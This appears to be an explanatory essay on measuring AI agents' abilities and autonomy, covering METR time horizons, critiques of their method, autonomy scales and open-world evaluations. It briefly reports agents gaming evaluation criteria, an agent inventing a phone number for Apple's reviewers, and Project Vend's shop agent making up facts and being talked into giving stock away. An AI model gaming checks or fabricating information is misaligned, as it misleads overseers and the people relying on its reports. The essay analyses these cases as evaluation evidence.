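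Agents with equal scores may have different strengths. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tie on average in ExpertCrowd-SWE, but their scores differ by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. An airline choosing between two tied agents would learn more from their results on its most common requests than from a more precise average.

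## What does a time horizon measure?

METR, an independent evaluator, measures agents on a scale of human working time to avoid the ceiling of a percentage score. An agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The paper's graph of the results is now often cited in arguments about how fast AI is improving.

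### How METR finds a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. The test version it introduced in January 2026 has 228 of them: 66 short software tasks, 157 tasks from the HCAST collection, and 5 machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. They range from a second to more than 20 hours of work, and most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, such as writing a certain function or training a classifier.

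METR then times skilled professionals as they attempt the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is √(1 × 4), or two hours, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human times for 29 per cent of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

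METR first chooses a scaffold for the model using a separate, smaller set of tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. Many of the older results come from eight runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and human review to check the runs for signs of cheating, and several reviewers decide whether to change a flagged score. It also checks that the agent had enough tokens, because a low token limit can shorten the measured horizon several-fold, as AISI's cybersecurity results showed.

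Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, the curve is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. When *t* equals *h*, the right side is zero and *p* is 50 per cent, so *h* is the 50 per cent horizon. The slope *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. The fitting program finds the *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar ones, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

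Solving the equation for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

*t* = *h* × 2^(−ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*β*).

Take an agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6. For an 80 per cent success rate, ln(0.8/0.2) is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. The tasks must therefore be 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours, which is about 48 minutes. (METR's own formula uses natural logarithms of the task lengths, which turns this slope of 0.6 into about 0.87.) The same curve predicts these success rates:

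| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

The success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer. The agent fails one in twelve of the 15-minute tasks and solves nearly a quarter of tasks four times as long as its horizon. An agent with the same 4-hour horizon would have an 80 per cent horizon of 92 minutes if the slope were 1, and 22 minutes if it were 0.4.

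METR estimates the uncertainty in *h* by randomly resampling its data many times, at the level of task families, tasks within them and runs at each task, and fitting the curve again each time. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval, which has historically ranged from about half the estimate to about double it.

### From one hour to 27

On the 170 tasks of the original test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a horizon of 56 minutes. METR calculated that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

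METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, describes the first large revision. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat. It then tested 14 models again. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, but some of them moved a long way:

| Model | Original tasks | Version 1.1 | Change |
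|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Changing the tasks made the trend steeper, because the estimated time horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose. The estimated doubling time for models released since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

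Agents soon became too capable for the revised test as well. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Finding the 50 per cent point requires tasks that the agent usually fails, and few were left. Cotra writes that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that would take a person more than 8 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

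METR responded with harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

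In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After the reading for Opus 4.6, she considered that forecast much too conservative, but the November maximum turned out close to it. This shows the danger of revising a forecast because of one reading with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. It doesn't show that progress slowed after February, because the two sets of tasks differ.

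### Tasks that need judgement

The November update also included work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. Models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

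One would expect this kind of gap from the way developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, and success is easy to reward when a program can check the code or proof but much harder to reward when the task is to choose a research question. Thomas Kwa of METR, who helped write the 2025 paper, points out that any task with automatic scoring can also serve as a training exercise. To keep its tests from overestimating real performance, METR would have to make them more realistic than the exercises AI companies use, and he calls this hard.

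The judgement tasks are therefore a useful check on the headline figure, although they yield no time horizon. Their results are also harder to interpret. To judge how poor the models' evaluation designs were, we would need to know how many human designs the same METR staff would have approved. These staff design evaluations for a living, so their standard for a useful one is probably high.

### What a horizon doesn't mean

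A 4-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks took people, not to how long an agent can work alone, as many people assume. An agent that runs all night without supervision might have a horizon of ten minutes. On tasks that it completes, an agent is typically several times faster than a person, partly because it often writes a program in one go and has less to look up. An agent with a 4-hour horizon might therefore finish a 4-hour task in under an hour.

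By definition, an agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and the failures may be hard to predict from length alone. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which then had an estimated horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone delegating a task of this length to GPT-5 would need to know which of these groups it belonged to.

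For some jobs, Kwa writes, an agent is worth using only if it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. On the example curve above, the 98 per cent horizon is less than three minutes, and that figure is extrapolated from a formula with two parameters. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2 per cent of them were broken, no agent could score above 98 per cent, and every agent's measured 99 per cent horizon would be zero.

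A third misreading is that the horizon applies to all kinds of work. When METR applied its method to other domains, horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with a 4-hour horizon in software would then have a horizon of 2.4 to 6 minutes in visual computer use. Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

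In some fields, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether an agent will succeed, so a time horizon there would mean little. Nguyen and Fithian mention as examples METR's own attempt with questions about videos and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that covered a broad range of economically relevant tasks. OpenAI found in SWE-Lancer that the price of a programming job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Kwa says he doesn't know why.

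Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than the work in most jobs. They require no knowledge of a company's history or existing code, and they involve no other people. METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in 2 hours. Somebody who already knew the project might do the same work much faster. Agents in the 2025 study did worse on messier tasks, and agents also do worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks score it.

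Someone at the airline's service desk might need ten minutes to move the traveller to the evening flight. The example curve predicts 94 per cent success on ten-minute tasks, but the airline can't use that number because the curve is based on tasks whose instructions include all the necessary information, while the airline's customers leave things out and change their minds.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between the benchmark and real work. He compares 80 per cent horizons that he projects from METR's trend with data on tasks inside OpenAI and Google, and finds the projections 33 and 41 times as long. These ratios don't measure an error in METR's readings, because Naam reconstructs the horizons from a different index, which combines many benchmarks, and the companies' tasks differ in kind from METR's. His comparison is better evidence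 against applying the software trend to all of a company's research.

### How reliable are the human times?

METR's time horizons depend on how long people took to complete the tasks, and METR leaves out failed attempts. Suppose three engineers try a task. One finishes in 2 hours, and the other two give up after 6 hours. METR records a length of 2 hours, although the task would probably take a typical engineer much longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts would lengthen the agents' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

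Kwa agrees that including the failures would increase the estimated task lengths. METR left them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, and the hours they spent are then little evidence of its length. This is a fair reason to exclude those failures, but not the failures of people who found the task too hard. For that second group, ErnestScribbler's correction goes in the right direction.

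Other errors make horizons too long. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that last 8 hours or more. METR timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the length of the rest. In an analysis for METR, Alexander Barry compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that 80 per cent of the estimates lie within a factor of four of the true length. With errors that large, some tasks are counted among the longest only because somebody overestimated them. An agent that solves one of these gets credit for a longer task than it completed.

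Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the task lengths, observing how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to lengths with no noise. For the best models of early 2026, this suggested horizons about 30 per cent shorter. The method is rough, and he couldn't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60 per cent.

A time horizon also depends on which people are timed. The engineers at a leading AI company would be faster than METR's contractors, and any engineer is faster on a familiar project. METR acknowledges that its times are probably too long for professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs, so a 4-hour horizon would be shorter if it were based on those professionals' times. No choice of people is neutral, so a horizon is meaningful only with a description of the people timed.

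### Sensitivity to tasks and curves

The number of tasks near an agent's horizon can be very small. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by shash42, points out that the original test had only 14 tasks between 1 and 4 hours. Most of the six in the upper half of that range came from cybersecurity contests. The post argues that a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests, since the topics of the tasks are public. It gives no evidence that any company has done so. A model's horizon could also rise or fall by hours without any intent to game the test, depending on how much cybersecurity its developer happened to include in training.

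Barry found that a few tasks can greatly change a model's time horizon. About 15 per cent of the tasks in version 1.1 are public, and leaving out these 34 tasks changed most models' horizons by no more than 5 to 10 per cent. Opus 4.6's horizon, however, fell by 40 per cent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of its excellent results on RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones, so the high scores may well be genuine. Even if they are, the estimate is imprecise because it depends so heavily on a few tasks.

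A time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents occasionally fail at them. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, where there is little data to correct it. Barry demonstrated the effect by treating every Opus 4.6 run on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled.

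He also describes an outright mistake, which METR corrected in March 2026. Its software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. Together, the reanalyses give a sense of how far a reading can move without any change in the agent:

| Change to the method | Effect on 50% horizons |
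|---|---|
| Take failed human attempts into account (ErnestScribbler) | 28–47% longer |
| Correct for errors in task lengths (Barry) | About 30% shorter for the best models; possibly 0–60% |
| Treat every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task (Barry) | 10–15% shorter for recent models |
| Use another reasonable curve (Barry) | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Use only private tasks (Barry) | Usually within 5–10%; 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 |

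Adding these up would overcorrect, since several of them address overlapping problems. Most of Barry's alternatives gave results inside METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any decision about the analysis.

Barry compared the alternatives by fitting each curve without one family of tasks and then testing its predictions on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which suggests that METR's separate slopes partly fit noise. Two agents with equal 50 per cent horizons can have different 80 per cent horizons only if their slopes differ, so small differences between 80 per cent horizons deserve little weight.

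### Is every doubling the same size?

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption with METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line with a flexible one:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *βf*(log₂ *t*).

Here *α* is the ability of a particular model, and *f* is a spline, a smooth curve that never decreases. All the models share the same *f*, which converts human time into difficulty for AI.

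The conversion from task length to difficulty is close to a straight line for most lengths but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an agent, a typical 30-minute task in METR's collection is hardly more difficult than a 2-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold and look the same on METR's graph.

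Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a fuller version, which allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. On all 12 measures they tried, both versions predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did. The improvement came largely from models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide. The analysis therefore changes the horizon estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than the recent ones, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

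They are more doubtful about the future. Tasks longer than those in the collection could have another flat stretch or a steep one, and a straight line fitted to shorter tasks would not show either. For example, if tasks of 30 and 100 hours were about equally hard for agents, horizons could triple within weeks without much improvement in the models.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects more generally that a benchmark may show that one model is better than another but not how much better, because a small step in the score can correspond to a large step in ability or to almost none. Measuring in human hours gives the scale a unit that people understand, but equal steps on the scale don't necessarily represent equal steps in ability, and in the flat stretch they don't.

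Still, one of Nguyen and Fithian's results partly supports METR. When they rescaled their estimates of each model's ability, *α*, to fit METR's graph, the points almost exactly matched METR's horizons. The graph may therefore be a good record of the models' ability on this collection of tasks, even for the years in which its labels in minutes are misleading.

### Why the trend is steadier than the readings

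In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, individual horizons changed by a factor of up to 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. This is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If METR's contractors took twice as long as the experts one has in mind, every task length and every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same.

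An error in the task lengths changes the trend only if it grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose the 1-hour tasks really take most professionals an hour, but the 16-hour tasks would take them 32 hours, because METR gave the longer tasks to unusually good engineers. A measured rise in the horizon from 1 to 16 hours would then be five doublings instead of four, and a measured doubling time of five months would really be four. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this bias and has asked METR for the data to do so.

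Kwa defends METR's work in a similar way. He thinks many people overstate the precision of the horizons. When METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from under 2 hours to more than 20, he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He cared about the slope of the long-run trend. Even sizeable errors in the human times have little effect on that slope, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000. But he concedes his colleague Tom Cunningham's point that errors in the lengths of the long tasks, which are mostly estimates, could distort the apparent acceleration during 2025.

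This defence is convincing for the claim that horizons have grown exponentially over several years, but less so for the exact rate of growth. Changing the tasks in January 2026 shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, more than any correction to the human times did. The 3.6-month figure comes from yet another set of tasks, so we can't attribute the whole drop from the original seven months to faster progress.

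Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in extrapolated dates. A working month is about 167 hours, and Kwa expected on the old trend that horizons would reach it in 2030. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, horizons would reach a month in about September 2027 with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and in the middle of 2028 with one of seven months. Kwa warns against reading much into such dates. People usually do month-long projects with others, whereas every task in the collection he describes is self-contained and involves no conversation with a person. It isn't clear whether an agent with a one-month horizon would need a manager's feedback during that month.

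### What horizons show about planning

METR's idea of a task does relate to planning, because a long task has to be a connected piece of work. METR explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. The typical example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier attempts. Success at such a task is better evidence of planning than success at many unrelated ones.

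A time horizon doesn't separate planning from the other things that make a task slow for people. Somebody may need 8 hours because the steps depend on one another, because there is a lot of code to type, or because the documentation is long. An agent that types and reads quickly, or remembers the documentation from training, can save most of that time without planning. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that a task can take people longer without being harder for an agent, although Nguyen and Fithian don't establish the cause. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* suggests other reasons why human time is only loosely related to difficulty for an agent, such as poorly measured human times and tasks that rely on websites that have since changed.

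Sinha and colleagues' calculation showed that horizons could also lengthen because agents make fewer slips per step, without any improvement in planning. METR's data give some reason to doubt that this fully explains the longer horizons. If random slips gave an agent a 50 per cent chance of success on every task near its horizon, it would get the same result in all six runs only about 3 per cent of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). GPT-5 got the same result every time on about two thirds of such tasks. Across all models and tasks in METR's data, 83 per cent of the sets of runs had the same result throughout, compared with about 60 per cent under the standard curve if runs were independent.

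An agent that fails the same task every time probably lacks something specific that the task requires, which could equally be the ability to plan, a piece of knowledge or a tool. Random slips could also produce the pattern if tasks that take people equally long require very different numbers of steps from an agent. A tester could distinguish these explanations by building pairs of tasks that take people the same amount of time, one made of independent steps and one in which early choices limit later ones. If agents had much shorter horizons on the second kind, planning would be the likely bottleneck, and growth in that horizon would be evidence that agents are getting better at planning.

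## How much autonomy do the results show?

Finishing METR's self-contained tasks shows what an agent can do after someone else has set the goal and gathered the information. An employer who wants to let an agent work unsupervised also needs to know how often a person would have to step in and what would happen if nobody did.

### Levels by the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that assess their own agents, traces the practice to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment from a distance. For agents it adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues. At the airline they might look like this:

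| Level | User's role | Who does what | The service desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action | An employee tells the agent which booking to cancel |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time | The employee picks the flight while the agent works out the fare |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks about facts and preferences | The agent plans the rebooking and asks which evening flight would suit |
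| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or a step is risky | The agent asks for a "yes" before it cancels the ticket |
| 5 | Observer | The user can watch or switch the agent off | The agent rebooks travellers and staff read the log |

A level describes a design, so a developer can assign one before the agent has done any work. It shows who is supposed to decide, but not whether the user actually fills the assigned role. An employee who clicks "yes" 200 times a day without reading is formally an approver but acts as an observer. Feng and colleagues list such "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at level 4.

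The names and numbers of the levels also differ between scales. Lassiter and Bent describe an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI system is the "consultant" at level 2 and acts only when a person calls on it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the consultant, at level 3, and the agent leads. Calling an agent "consultant-level" therefore doesn't make clear whether it mostly waits for requests or mostly leads the work.

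Lassiter and Bent also write that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet, whereas Feng and colleagues put two existing systems at level 5, the top of their scale: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which writes research papers. Any agent qualifies for level 5 if its design gives the user only a log and an off switch.

### Code, settings and records of use

A tester can check a claimed level of autonomy by reading the scaffold's code. The code shows which tools the agent can call, whether a booking goes through without confirmation and when a run has to stop. This check takes little work, and it can establish that some actions are impossible. For example, an agent can't cancel a ticket if it has no cancellation tool and no other way into the database.

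An agent's code shows what the agent is allowed to do, which isn't always what it does, and users can often change the settings. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval before each action by default, so someone who inspected only the defaults would put it low on the scale. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026), a study of millions of interactions, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 per cent of the time. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent.

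Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the difference to people moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction. Testers would have concluded that supervision was fading if they had counted only approvals, or increasing if they had counted only interruptions.

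Turn length is another possible measure of autonomy, but a poor one, because a faster model finishes the same work sooner with the same freedom. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds. The length of the longest turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, partly because the longest turns grew smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But this could equally mean that people intervened less because the models improved, which wouldn't imply that the models could handle more autonomy than they were given. Anthropic also mentions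 METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can handle tasks that take people nearly five hours, whereas only about one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasts longer than 42 minutes. It rightly warns that the two figures aren't comparable, since METR counts human working time.

Anthropic examined 998,481 individual tool calls by agents that other companies build on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 per cent of them, and 0.8 per cent looked irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Claude classified the calls and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But it also notes that a customer may review the agent's work later, outside the records, which would make the estimates too low.

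A low share of irreversible actions can also be misleading, because a much larger share of tasks may include one. If each action had an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, about 55 per cent of tasks with 100 actions would include at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). In practice, some kinds of agent probably account for most irreversible actions.

People were involved in 67 per cent of tool calls for the most complex goals, compared with 87 per cent for the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many. Using OpenAI's records, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than 10 per cent of users ran three or more agents at once at some point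 each week. These figures count requests, so they don't show that the agents did the work.

Records of use show how much autonomy people grant an agent. To find out how much autonomy it can handle, someone has to watch it work without intervening.

### What a benchmark leaves out

Most benchmarks withhold human help, but they also remove many of the situations in which an agent would need it. In Claude Code's records, when the agent stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of these stops). Another 13 per cent were to clarify a vague request. A benchmark task usually has a single accepted result, so its designers have already made the choice and clarified the request.

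When people interrupted Claude Code, it was most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent). Benchmark designers put the necessary context in the prompt or somewhere the agent can find it. At a real airline, much of it would be in the heads of the staff, who know, for instance, that the last evening flight is usually late and that connecting passengers shouldn't be on it.

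Other people are hard to simulate. The simulated customer in τ-bench follows a script and does not try to cheat. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop with real customers. An early version lost nearly all its revenue through poor planning, made-up facts and excessive discounts. A later one reported a profit every week, until staff of the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving all its products away.

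Mistakes in a benchmark also have no effect beyond a lower score. The harness restores the database after every run, so nobody loses a seat when an agent cancels the wrong ticket.

The benchmark even specifies what the agent should work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, sorts the work of the company's research agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The agents' output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning, the kind a manager does when the goal is still open, remained a minimal part of it.

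### Passing the tests and doing usable work

An automatic test checks the properties its designers thought of. A person who judges the whole result also asks whether the code is readable, fits the project and can be maintained. METR has found that agents do worse when judged this way than when scored automatically. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues write in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that project maintainers would reject many of the SWE-bench patches that pass the tests, and elsewhere in the essay that they would reject most of them.

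The size of this effect matters a great deal to employers. If an agent passes the tests on 80 per cent of tasks and maintainers accept half of those patches, it has finished 40 per cent of the tasks. A person has to tidy the other patches, though they may still save time because tidying a patch can be quicker than writing one.

Human judgement is also imperfect, because maintainers disagree with each other and reject patches written by people too, sometimes over taste. To learn how much of the rejection is due to the agent, a tester would have to include patches by experienced programmers and hide from the maintainers who wrote each one.

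### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose testing agents on real work. An open-world evaluation, as they define it, typically takes place in a real setting and consists of one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past obstacles, and the testers judge the result mainly by reading the logs. Kapoor and colleagues treat these criteria as loose and include some evaluations run in closed environments.

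Their 2026 survey covers ten such evaluations from the preceding year or so. One by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators is the most informative about autonomy. They asked Claude Code and Codex to train a neural network to behave like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and produced solutions that gamed the criteria. With a person guiding it, Claude Code succeeded, and the network could solve problems of a kind absent from its training data. Claude Code therefore had at least part of the ability the task required, but it could not complete the task autonomously.

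Several others produced large pieces of software:

- Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude write a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, for about $20,000. It compiled the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.
- Wilson Lin of the company Cursor ran hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents for a week. They wrote a web browser of more than a million lines, which could display simple sites but was far from ready for the public.
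- An engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites. The announcement reported 94 per cent coverage for $1,100, and later analyses found lasting security problems.

Kapoor and colleagues think the arguments about the compiler and the browser arose because the projects never specified what they were measuring. The results were impressive as tests of whether agents can work productively for days on a well-defined goal, but much less so as products. Users complained of basic faults, such as the compiler failing to compile "hello world".

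The agents did best where they could check whether their work was right. The compiler had standard test suites, and the Next.js project relied heavily on tests that people had written. In another case, Andrej Karpathy let an agent change anything about the training of a small language model, in five-minute experiments. Within two days it had cut the time needed to reach a fixed standard by 11 per cent. The agent was free to choose its methods, but Karpathy had supplied the goal and the measure of success.

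Results of this kind become outdated quickly. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck for nearly 80 hours in one part of the game Pokémon Red. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October 2026, GPT-6 Astra was winning 98 per cent of its runs at Slay the Spire, a strategy game that also requires long stretches of play without help. At the hardest setting it won 17 per cent, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent.

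### An app for the App Store

Kapoor and colleagues belong to CRUX, a group of 17 researchers who plan to run open-world evaluations regularly. In the first one, an agent had to build an iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team chose an easy app because they wanted to see whether the agent could handle the rest of the process: certificates, a public privacy policy, Apple's forms and a review by people the agent couldn't control.

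The agent consisted of Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It wrote a breathing-exercise app, published the privacy policy and submitted everything in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app. Meanwhile, the agent was set to check the status every five minutes, or nearly 2,900 times, which accounts for most of the total cost of about $1,000.

The agent made two notable errors. It lost track of where the team had stored the login details for Apple's developer account, and a person had to help. It also made up a phone number to give Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the fake number only when it read the logs. The finished app works, apart from a sound switch that does nothing.

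The invented number may partly reflect the test's design. The team had told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it. That instruction makes it easier to compare agents by how much help they need, but it also gives an agent a reason to make something up when it should ask for help.

"One intervention" also leaves out much of the human work. The team chose the task, spent about eight hours and $50 on the set-up, did two dry runs that stopped before reaching Apple's systems, created the accounts and checked in once a day. Apple's rules required a person to approve the final release, which is an approver's role on Feng and colleagues' scale. However, someone who wanted to flood the App Store with apps would do the set-up only once, so the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing the result.

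### What a single run can establish

A single success shows that something is possible but gives little evidence of how often it would happen. An agent with a 5 per cent chance of success would still succeed in one run out of 20, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, one success in one run rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. Kapoor and colleagues accept that these evaluations can't rank agents, because two runs by the same agent may differ more than runs by two different agents.

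Selective reporting also makes agents look more autonomous than they are. Suppose 20 teams each give an agent a task that it has a 10 per cent chance of finishing. The probability that at least one team sees a success is 88 per cent (1 − 0.9²⁰), and teams that see a success are the most likely to write about it. Companies that sell the models ran several of the evaluations in the survey. CRUX reduces this problem by publishing its plans in advance and including people with different expectations about AI, but it doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still picks the tasks.

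The logs of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, too many for anyone to read closely, so reading them doesn't fully settle how autonomous the agent was. The internet also changes, so an agent that succeeds next year may have found a published account of how this year's agent did it.

These faults are serious when a result is used as a measurement, but they matter less when it is used as a warning. Apple needs to know that agents can get apps through its review, but it can start preparing without a precise success rate. An airline that plans to let an agent handle thousands of bookings does need a precise rate, and a single well-documented rebooking would be of little use to it.

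### When a benchmark understates ability

Benchmark designers need hundreds of runs, so they keep each one cheap and rarely include tasks as large as a $20,000 compiler project. Small obstacles can also lower a score. If a website shows an agent a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, the agent may fail a task it could otherwise have done. In an open-world evaluation, a person can solve the puzzle and let the agent continue, or fix a fault in the set-up during a dry run.

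Kapoor and colleagues call such failures incidental to the ability under test, and they are right when the aim is to estimate the most that an agent can do. But the failures matter to a claim about autonomy. If the airline's agent meets a CAPTCHA on a partner's website with nobody there to help, the traveller doesn't get a seat, even if the agent could have managed the rest of the task. A tester who removes obstacles by hand gets a better estimate of ability but a worse one of unattended work, so the same experiment can't supply both figures unless the testers record each piece of help.

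### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested whether AI agents can do its staff's work. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho gave agents three of his tasks, and they failed all three. Epoch AI then built a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart describe. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and research project design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new employee would get, with one attempt and no help.

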